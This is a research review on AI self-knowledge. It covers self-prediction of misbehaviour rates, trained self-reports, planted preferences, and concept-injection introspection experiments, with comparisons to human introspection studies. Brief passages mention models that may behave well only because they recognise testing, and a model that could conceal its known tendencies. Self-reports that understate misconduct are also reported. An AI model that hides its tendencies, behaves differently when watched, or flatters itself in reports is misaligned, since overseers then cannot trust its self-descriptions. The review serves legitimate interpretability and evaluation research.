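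MacCoun had the same worry about his human observers. A model may use the same silent trial run to answer for "you" and for "AI agents in general", so a tie between the two does not show that it relied only on general theory. Scoring its answers against several models' behaviour is a better test here, because a private trial run should fit that model's own behaviour best. That test found the advantage of 0.02.

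The advantage had looked larger in the development data, where it reached 0.21 for using forbidden tools and 0.17 for exam accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar predicted in writing that it would appear again in both cases, but on the held-out data it was −0.11 and 0.03. The check with named models used the same development data, so its result may be just as fragile.

### How much there was to know

A model cannot show self-knowledge on an evaluation where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

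1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. On exam accuracy the share is about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. On breaking the airline's rules the share is about 0.97, but the question shows only the opening of a conversation that can run to 40 steps, and the held-out data contain just seven conditions.

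Demographic bias offers the best test because about three-quarters of the reliable variation is specific to the model, and the question includes everything the model saw when it made the decision. Even in this test, answers about "you" and answers about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

There is some positive evidence, however. After the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, a model's item-by-item predictions about itself still correlated with its own behaviour, at 0.12 on average, 0.15 on demographic bias and 0.21 on sycophancy. Kraut and Lewis found a similar correlation of 0.15 in people, although they controlled for observers' guesses instead. The models' predictions therefore contain some information that other models' behaviour does not provide. This could be self-knowledge, or it could be a good reading of the items that is not otherwise reflected in this particular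 set of models.

The study cannot rule out that self-reports improve moderately with capability. Those from the more capable models were 0.02 better than those from the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The researchers had hoped to show that any improvement was negligible. This was one of thirteen claims they made in advance, and they list it among the three that failed. Some capable models also never misbehaved in some of the agentic tests, perhaps because they recognised that they were being tested. A model that knows its tendencies but conceals them would also produce much the same data as one that does not know them.

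### Reading one's own record

A model can also describe itself correctly by reading records of its past behavior. When given its measured rates in some conditions, each model scored 0.19 at predicting its rates in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model serving as an outside analyst, scored 0.28 using the same records.

The analyst may simply be better at spotting patterns. To control for that, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the records of all six. Models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25). This is self-perception as Bem described it, in that the useful knowledge is in the record and anyone who has the record can use it.

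The result matters for AI products that keep logs or memories of earlier sessions. If such a system reports that it tends to give in to users, it might be right for the same reason its developer would be right after reading the logs.

### The flattering shift

Models predict different rates of behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, though the two sets of answers track the models' actual behaviour about equally well. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact test items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so the finding needs a new test.

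The lower answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On choosing answers for points, answers to the generic question, about AI agents in general, overestimated the models' rates by 31 percentage points on average, while answers to the question about "you" were only 2 points too low. Over all nine evaluations, the generic question removes much of the bias, but its typical error is no smaller (27 percentage points, against 25). It therefore makes a model's answers less flattering, but it doesn't make any single answer more reliable.

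Part of the shift may come from models treating "Would you do this?" as a question about policy and "How often does a typical assistant do this?" as a request for an estimate. In the development data, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the generic ones. Naming the misconduct plainly pushed predictions further toward zero. When asked in neutral terms about choosing answers for points, one Gemini model predicted that it would do so 75% of the time on average, but this fell to zero when the question described the behavior as picking the wrong answer for points.

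People flatter themselves in a similar way. In a study Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published in 2000, 83% of students said they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale, and they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. In fact, 43% did. The students were quite realistic about other people but much too optimistic about themselves. Epley and Dunning argued that people judge others by how people generally act but themselves by their own good intentions, which is close to the difference between an estimate and a policy.

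The comparison is limited because group percentages do not show whether the students who said they would buy were more likely to do so. In 2006, Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about others, but also better at distinguishing who would act from who wouldn't. So people's self-predictions were flattering but reflected some self-knowledge. The models' answers had the same kind of bias and almost none of that self-knowledge.

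### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from 2024, when Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own replies. They asked, for instance, what the second character of a reply would be. Then they added a rival:

1. Train Llama 70B on facts about its own replies.
2. Train GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's replies.
3. Ask both models about Llama's replies to new types of prompt.

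Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. General ability cannot explain this result, since each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did. A lack of training doesn't seem to explain it either, because the other model's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

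A second experiment tested whether the self-predictions would follow a change in behaviour. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered, though the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Self-predictions would shift in this way if the model silently worked out its answer before predicting it, but a memorised description could not have changed without new training on self-prediction.

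However, the advantage applied to narrow features of short replies. Trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage on sycophancy, since Llama predicted whether it would switch its answer after "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's switches with 76.5%. So on sycophancy, the one tendency that both studies examined, the study with the stronger evidence of privileged access found the same as Blandfort and Pawar.

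Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four newer models, and their results suggest how the two studies fit together. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting its reply to a single prompt, but its reports about how often it behaves in certain ways barely moved, from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting one reply and knowing a tendency seem to be separate abilities, so training a model to predict its replies does not teach it its tendencies.

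They tentatively suggest that a model already computes its next reply when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that result to the answer. No single computation contains a rate across many situations. This may be true of tendencies such as giving in to users, but the gambling model fits the explanation poorly. The constant push that Wang and colleagues found in similar models is present in every computation, which might be why such models can report their taste for risk without practice. Whether a model can report a disposition may depend on how it implements that disposition.

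### When training the report changes the behaviour

The obvious remedy is to train models on the truth about their tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They showed a model several questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to, and trained it to give its measured rate. After training, all four models were better at predicting how far they lean towards "yes" on new kinds of question.

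But the training also changed that leaning, by an average of 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B, where 1 is the difference between never and always. Training can therefore make a correct description out of date as the model learns it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's reports after training correlated more strongly with the old behaviour in the training record (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). The result for Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, is less clear. Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes the model it used to be, but in their figures its reports fit the new behaviour better (0.93) than the old (0.74).

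Training can also make a model's behaviour easier to predict, which looks like better self-knowledge. After training, Gemma's reports about its demographic bias improved by 0.41. However, the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma's behaviour better than before, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be self-knowledge. The same subtraction removes more than half of Llama's gain of 0.22. The remaining gains were narrow and did not carry over reliably to other evaluations.

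Anyone who trains a model to report on itself therefore has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. If the behaviour has changed, comparing the reports with the earlier record will make the training look more successful than it was.

### Similarity between models

A model might predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models are different. The other model learned from different data and works differently inside, so it may be bad at imitating anything the first model does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, aimed to control for this by including near-copies, such as versions of a model that differ only in the random numbers their training started from.

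They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. For each pair they took two measurements. The direct one uses the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other comes from asking the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. If models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language, model A's answers should match A's direct preferences better than those of a near-copy.

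The more two models resembled each other, the better one's answers matched the other's preferences. A model's answers matched its own preferences no better than this trend would predict, and if anything slightly worse. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even with random strings of words that have no correct continuation.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows the advantage was an illusion. Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training, so the two studies agree about untrained models. To test the point about similarity, researchers would need to train a near-copy of Llama on the facts about Llama and see whether it predicts Llama's behavior as well as Llama does.

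Even if the near-copy succeeded, however, Llama might still have access to its own behaviour. The copy could use its own unspoken response to the prompt to predict Llama's correctly, because the two models respond alike. Comparing a model with a near-copy is therefore a strict test of whether it knows more about itself than *any* outsider, but a poor way to tell whether it consults itself at all. Among the Song team's models, versions with different random starts had such similar direct preferences that self-knowledge could give little advantage. Their comparison with less closely related models from the same family is more informative because those preferences did differ, and there too models had no advantage in reporting their own.

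Their questions also differ from those Binder and colleagues asked. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model could answer it well by using a grammar rule instead of its own probabilities. Linguists treat such judgments as evidence of what a speaker knows implicitly. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a model's answers that way, because their correlation with the model's own direct preferences never exceeded .25. But it doesn't show that models fail to answer questions about themselves, because none of its questions were about the model.

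### Stated preferences that do predict behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published results that seem to point the other way. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which recipient in each pair they preferred. They used the answers to build a ranking for each model. Then, in separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to give money to.

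The stated rankings predicted this advice almost perfectly, with correlations from .94 to .98. They also predicted refusals, which nobody had asked the models about. A model more often refused to advise at all when its less preferred recipients were involved (.57 to .83). Because the conversations were separate, self-perception cannot explain these results.

The effect on the quality of the models' work was much weaker. The researchers told models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required planning and tools, the researchers found no effect of preference.

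Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that forced choices between two options mix a model's preferences up with other things. Slama and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they also asked each model to rank 36 recipients at once and got nearly the same order as from its forced choices (.91 to .92). Such consistency is common. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94% of its other choices, on average, across seven models and four topics.

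These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because stating a preference and predicting one's behaviour are different tasks. "Which charity do you prefer?" and "Which charity should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so a model may answer both from the same disposition without describing that disposition. Predicting how often it will give in to users, however, requires the model to have some information about itself.

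The results also don't show that the preferences belong to one model rather than to AI assistants in general. A forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that preferences elicited by a similar method were "generally pretty similar across models". If that holds for the 72 recipients, one model's stated ranking would predict another model's advice nearly as well as it predicts the first model's own advice. Slama and colleagues could check this without a new experiment by comparing each model's stated preferences with the other four models' advice, since they collected rankings and advice on the same recipients from all five models.

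## Self-reports that beat an outsider's guess

A person multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will probably reach 315, which is 7 times 45, on the way to 765. If asked at that moment what they are thinking, they can answer "315". A person adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to report, because the answer just comes to mind. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, used problems like these to explain which self-reports psychologists should trust.

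Their model assumes that short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People can put these into words directly. Some of them pass into long-term memory before new ones displace them, and people may or may not find them there later. The steps by which we recognise a word or carry out a well-practised skill never enter short-term memory, so nobody can report them. The accuracy of a report should therefore depend on when the psychologist asks, and what the question is:

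- *During the task* ("Say what you are thinking"): accurate as far as it goes, though people leave things out.
- *Immediately afterwards* ("What do you remember thinking?"): mostly accurate, because some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory.
- *After many trials* ("How did you do these tasks?"): unreliable, because people have to generalise from patchy memories and may fall back on theories about how one ought to do such tasks.
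- *About causes or alternatives* ("Why did you do that?", "What if the story had been different?"): often an inference from the start, because the answer may never have been in memory.

Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies behind Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism mostly asked questions of the last two kinds, often after a delay. Like other critics, they object that people who saw only one version of the material cannot remember what difference it made. They also point out a neglected detail of Maier's two-cord experiment. The people who failed to mention his hint were those who said the solution came in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint.

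Defenders of self-reports draw some of their best evidence from a 1963 study by Dulany and O'Connell, in which people stated a rule before placing each card in a pile. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. The consistency is impressive, but a rule that someone has just stated may guide what they do next. The study shows that people can report a plan, which Nisbett and Wilson never denied.

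The model also makes it easy to excuse a wrong report, because one can always say that the person had not attended to the matter. Ericsson and Simon concede that they can only speculate about what people attended to in the studies they criticise. But the model does make a testable prediction. If thoughts are already in words, saying them aloud may slow them down but should not change them.

### When thinking aloud changes the thinking

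Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested this with 24 students and four tasks. Each student did one task in silence and another while thinking aloud. In the other two, they explained their thoughts after each problem. Under the model, thinking aloud would not interfere with two of the tasks but might interfere with the other two, because one put a heavy load on memory and the other required translating pictures into words.

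| Task | Expected effect on accuracy | Actual effect of thinking aloud | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff | None | 20 points more accurate | 22% longer |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Possible harm | 14 points less accurate | 7% longer |
| Picture puzzles | Possible harm | No reliable change | 7% longer |

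The model's prediction about the gambles was wrong, and its caution about the picture puzzles proved unnecessary. Each comparison involved only six students who thought aloud and six who worked in silence, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, though each student solved 45 problems. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have stopped taking shortcuts with the gambles because they knew someone was listening. If so, their reports could accurately describe how they chose while talking but not how they would have chosen in silence.

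The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the spoken thoughts were accurate, because nobody had an independent record of what the students were thinking. It does support the warning about later reports. When students explained a picture puzzle afterwards with only their answer in view, they made 4.6 statements on average, against 17.7 when thinking aloud. When they could see an addition problem again, they made more statements than when thinking aloud (13.3 against 10.1). Some may have reworked the sum and reported the new steps as the old ones, although others may have remembered steps they would not have had time to say aloud.

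### What mattered in a hundred choices

Thinking aloud reveals single thoughts. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also know how much each consideration counts in their decisions. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

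For a typical person, the two sets of weights correlated .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but the correlations were still .75 and .82 without them. People were less accurate about how they combined the attributes. Those who used a particular shortcut, such as looking only at the most important attribute, were about twice as likely to report using it as those who didn't use it.

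These figures are much higher than most earlier ones. One reason may be that the older studies assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results, whereas Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did so. Fitting the wrong model to someone's choices can make an accurate report look mistaken.

People could still produce a high correlation by watching their own choices, since 100 choices are plenty to learn from. Morris and colleagues therefore matched deciders with observers, who saw all the decider's choices and earned money for estimating the weights accurately. The observers had the same evidence about behaviour and presumably much the same theories about what people want in a home, but the deciders were more accurate. MacCoun's much smaller study, which used a similar design, had found no reliable advantage for deciders.

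This is good evidence of privileged access but not yet of direct access, because the deciders had other private information. They might remember thinking "another tiny kitchen" while they chose, which is the kind of attended content that Ericsson and Simon expected people to report. They might also have known before the study began that they care about kitchens. The task also makes self-knowledge easier, because it openly displays every attribute again and again. We can learn little from the result about influences that people don't notice, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

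### Planting random weights in a model

One of those researchers, Adam Morris, also worked on a matching experiment with language models. With a model, researchers can choose the weights themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

1. They invented 100 choosers, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos, and Thor between refrigerators.
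2. For each chooser they drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. The chooser always took the option with the higher total of weight × attribute value.
3. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each chooser, without ever showing the weights.
4. They had the models make 50 new choices as each chooser and calculated the weights that the models had actually learned.
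5. In separate context windows, they showed the models further pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without asking for a choice. They averaged ten such answers for each chooser.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights with learned weights | .84 | .87 |
| Original model's reports with learned weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports with learned weights | .54 | .50 |
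| Same, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |

General theories about what people want cannot explain the .54 and .50. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the original models, which had only such theories to use, did little or no better than chance. The models that produced those figures also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because no choices were in the context window when they answered. Their answers are therefore transferred self-reports.

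For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the planted weights of 50 choosers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. Knowing one chooser's weights doesn't help a model guess another's, so the training must have improved how the models used or expressed information they already had. For example, it may have taught them to use the negative half of the scale.

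This training also improved models' reports about decisions they had not been trained on, where their native preferences guided the choice. This transfer is more promising than what Blandfort and Pawar found, since training models to predict single replies left their knowledge of their general tendencies unchanged. But it is also harder to interpret, because a model's native preferences probably resemble common human ones. An outsider could guess many of them, and a model that became better at stating common sense would seem to know itself better.

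### Where the reports could have come from

The original models correspond to observers who know nothing about the chooser. Morris and colleagues set a harder test, because their observers saw every choice. An outsider who had read Macbeth's 50 training choices could estimate his weights well. Plunkett and colleagues in effect did this when they calculated the learned weights from 50 choices, and their estimates correlated .84 and .87 with the planted weights. The models' reports were more accurate than an uninformed guess, but there is no sign that they would be more accurate than an estimate from someone who had seen the choices.

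The reports may also be recall. A model that learns to choose as Macbeth may pick up the fact that he dislikes high ceilings, much as it picks up facts about characters in novels. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. In the later experiment by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, the models' choices followed the hidden preferences well before their reports did. A model can therefore acquire a disposition before it can report it, but this delay fits both explanations, since either a stored fact or a way of accessing the disposition could take longer to develop.

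Separate context windows don't rule out self-simulation either. A model could silently choose between the two condos shown, then report heavier weights for the attributes on which its choice was better. One such answer would reflect the true weights poorly, but the researchers averaged ten. By a rough calculation, if the options differ at random and the choices follow the weights exactly, adding up the winners' advantages over ten choices gives estimates that correlate about .75 with the true weights. This is as high as the models scored even after training. If the models worked this way, each answer should give more weight to the attributes that favour one of the two condos shown, whereas if they retrieved a stored fact, the answer should be much the same whichever condos they saw.

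### Dispositions that a theory could guess

Plunkett and colleagues took their method from *Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. Betley's team ran the original version of the gambling experiment from the first section, training some models to seek risk and others to avoid it. When asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking".

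Some of these dispositions are easier to guess than others. An outsider who assumes that AI assistants are cautious would be right about a model trained to avoid risk but wrong about one trained to seek it. Random weights are a better test than either, because an outsider can get them wrong in many more ways than a question with two likely answers.

Researchers disagree about what Betley's result shows. Lindsey writes that the result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it reflects either introspective access or, at minimum, training that instilled the risky behaviour and the matching self-description together.

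The second reading needs fewer assumptions and fits research on the mechanism. Bozoukov and colleagues produced accurate self-descriptions with a rank-1 adapter, the simplest form of a common method that adds a small adjustment to a model's weights instead of retraining all of them. Such a simple change is unlikely to contain both a disposition and a separate stored description of it, which is some evidence against recall. But, like the push that Wang and colleagues found, it could shift both choices and answers without the model consulting its disposition. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that these changes were specific to one domain, so their results showed no sign of a general mechanism for self-description.

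### Putting in something that is not in the text

A model's activations depend on the text it is reading, so an outsider who reads the same text may be able to predict them. Singh and colleagues show how easily such predictions can be mistaken for introspection when the model makes them. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any further processing. When they based the groups on a pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

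Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no trace of the concept. Lindsey obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Before injecting the pattern, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought. An outsider who read only the question would have no basis for answering it.

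Claude Opus 4.1, which succeeded in about a fifth of trials at best, never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. It often noticed the injection before it had written anything that could give the concept away, which rules out self-perception. Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations:

- *The injection makes the model say yes.* He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes any more often.
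- *The model says yes because it wants to talk about bread.* He invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread either way. It still detected 18% of injections.

The ability depends heavily on the question, however. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised one.

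Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. His experiment meets these three conditions when it succeeds. The fourth is that the model must register its state internally before putting it into words, and he says he has only indirect evidence for this. His results show that an internal state can cause a report that an outsider could not match, but they don't establish how much of the state the report captures.

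### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's test with the planted word "bread" is closer to the human experiments with swapped photographs. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that a sentence brought to mind and planted "bread" as its answer. The model usually called it an accident.

The model could have reached this answer by self-simulation, working out afresh what it would have said. Or it could have consulted what it had been about to say, since a model can draw on activations from earlier in a conversation. Injecting the pattern for "bread" *before* the planted word made the model disown the word less often, but injecting it afterwards, while the model read the question, did not have a similar effect. A general push towards "bread" is therefore not enough to produce the change.

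The written conversation is identical with and without the injection, so an outsider reading it would have to make the same judgment both times. The model's judgment changes, so it must depend on something internal. This is much better evidence than a model rejecting a false claim about its choice when the true record is still in the conversation.

It is less clear what information the model uses. The injection may have created something like an intention to say "bread", or it may have changed how the model represents the sentence, so that "bread" seems a natural reply when the model works out the answer again. Lindsey describes a spectrum between these two possibilities and does not claim to know where the model falls on it.

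The model's report is also false when the injection works. It describes the word as intended, though Lindsey wrote it, and gives a made-up reason why the word came to mind. A report can therefore depend on an internal state, as grounding requires, and still be wrong about where the word came from.

### Detecting an injection without naming it

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none. With an injection at the best layer, Qwen detected it in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the concept correctly more than 14% of the time at any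 layer.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong answer, but it made up only 21.3% of the total. If a model had partly recognised the concept, its mistakes should have been related to it, as when someone says "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, and Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word. When asked simply to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a 97% probability.

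The correct names may not come from recognition either. An injection of "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model that has detected something and needs a word to complete its answer may drift towards the right one. Three further results support this:

- When the researchers made the model write the concept word earlier in the conversation, without comment, it named the concept much more often but detected injections only slightly more often.
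- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often as before. At the later layers, however, it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers tested, as if the injection needed time to win out over "apple".

The evidence does not fully support the term "content-agnostic". When the injection was at earlier layers, stopping it before the answer did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the right concept, so some trace of the concept must have survived in what the model had already processed. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace can affect an answer without the model recognising it. That is true, but their experiment does not show that this happened.

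Even detection needs careful controls. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that they had, so a yes at those layers is not evidence of self-knowledge. At one of the better layers, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own injection than to any of these control questions, so it does seem to have some sensitivity to its own state. But the raw detection rate overstates that sensitivity.

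Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people really detect that something has happened but make up a story about what it was. If the comparison holds, the report "I notice an injected thought about apples" may rest on access for the claim that a thought was injected and only on a guess for the claim that it was about apples, and a single score for the whole sentence would not separate the two.

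### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues asked what the model in Lindsey's experiment was detecting. Its state was unusual in every trial with an injection, so a model that could sense only that something was odd would score as well as one that could recognise interference with its activations.

To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only possible answers were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection, although they rarely did so on ordinary trials.

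The question was partly to blame for that mistake, because something unusual had happened and "injection" was the only answer that let the model report this. A fairer test added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's choices were then close to chance, and it favoured "injection" whatever had happened. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers, but it failed with three.

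Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and those models might do better. A model that confuses the two sources could also still have some access to its state. People who feel their heart racing can be wrong about whether coffee or worry is the cause and still know that it is racing. But the result removes a reason for believing that models have access to anything specific. In the gaslight condition, the oddity is in the prompt, where anyone can read it, and the models tested did not distinguish it from a change that only they could have detected.

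A very simple mechanism could produce the same reports. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow larger than some threshold. The rule would detect injections through a direct causal route, and no outsider with only the text could match it. But it would contain no information about the state beyond its size. It could not help the gambling model describe itself, because that model's preference for risk is present in every run and so is never unusual.

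## How far findings about people apply to language models

Experiments on people cannot show how a language model arrives at a description of itself. They can support a conclusion about models only as part of a longer argument:

1. People's fluent explanations of themselves often come from general theories or from watching what they did.
2. Language models have both of these sources: training text about minds and AI assistants, and their own earlier output in the context window.
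3. Ordinary training does not reward a model for having access to its own states.
4. So researchers should treat a model's self-report as inference until a control rules that out.

Anyone who claims that a model's self-reports come from access to its inner states has to provide evidence for that access. This doesn't mean the reports are usually wrong, since a model can infer its dispositions correctly from a good theory. The argument only partly depends on the human evidence, because a model could have learned to describe itself from text alone even if people always consulted their inner states. The human experiments show that a speaker can give confident, detailed explanations without access, so confidence and detail are poor evidence of access in a model too.

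### Causes and contents

The claim that people infer their self-reports is best supported for reports of causes, such as why a shopper chose a pair of stockings, and weaker for reports of contents, such as what someone is thinking while solving a problem. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2011 analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud alone had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, but asking them to describe or explain their thinking did change their performance. The difference suggests that people can voice their thoughts without first constructing an explanation, though it doesn't prove that the spoken thoughts were accurate.

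A self-report can also draw on both access and inference. In a 2021 choice-blindness experiment, which Šekrst and Geld also cite, Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface and found that people's reports reflected both internal evidence about their decision and misleading external feedback. The feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, much as Bem's theory predicts. A control that sorts reports into "access" or "inference" may therefore miss reports that combine the two.

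People are better at reporting mental contents than causes, but the same may not be true of language models. Ericsson and Simon explained the difference in people by short-term memory, which holds the thoughts a person can put into words. Nobody has shown that language models have a comparable store. The closest obvious counterpart is the text in the context window, which an outsider can also read.

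### Theories learned from people

Models may rely on theories even more than people do, because they learned to talk about themselves largely from people's explanations. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's self-descriptions changed little when it was asked again and resembled those of other models. One would expect both results if the models had all learned much the same picture of AI assistants.

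However, a person who explains his annoyance by what usually annoys people is at least applying a theory about people to a person. A model that applies the same theory to itself will be wrong wherever it works differently from people, as when Gemini claimed to have read its poem aloud. Text about AI assistants can also mislead a model, since much of it describes older models. General theory is a poor explanation of a model's self-report only when the report is correct and nobody could have predicted it from such texts, as with the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues planted.

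Self-perception is also easier to rule out in models. A man who says he likes brown bread could be inferring this from years of eating it, but a model in a fresh context normally has no record of its past behavior to infer from. An accurate self-report from a model is therefore better evidence against self-perception than the same report from a person would be.

### What training rewards

Most of a model's initial training consists of predicting text that others wrote, which rewards knowledge of those writers more than knowledge of the model's own states. Developers then reward answers that people prefer and, for tasks such as mathematics, correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither predicting text nor learning people's preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

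But an ability can be a by-product of training that didn't reward it. Training rewarded the gambling model for making risky choices, not for describing itself, yet the model described itself correctly, however it arrived at the description.

Sensitivity to injections could be another by-product. Writers often correct or apologise for an out-of-place word, so a model predicts text better if it detects that something was unexpected. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple signals in their own processing. The parts of the model that detect anomalies also contributed to reports of signals that arose without any intervention, although this transfer was only moderate. The study does not establish whether models have privileged access before such training.

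Developers can also deliberately train models to access their own internal states. In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer checkable questions about themselves, hoping the skill would extend to questions nobody can check, such as whether the model is conscious. Comșa and Shanahan object that this might produce a "mysterious" ability whose causes researchers cannot trace. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity.

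The premise about training therefore makes access less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is weaker evidence against access if the model's developer rewarded accurate self-reports, and outsiders often don't know whether the developer did.

### Differences between people and models as subjects

Psychologists usually have to compare groups, which is why Smith and Miller could object that the averages concealed what individuals knew. Researchers can run a model again on the same text with one fact changed, so they can measure how much the spilled coffee changed one particular judgment. But within a single run, the model has only one version of the file, so it is no better placed than a human reader to say what difference the coffee made.

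Researchers can also use activations to make checks that psychologists cannot. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Tracing its computation suggested that it reached "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers could use the same method to test a model's report that it had thought of Texas before answering.

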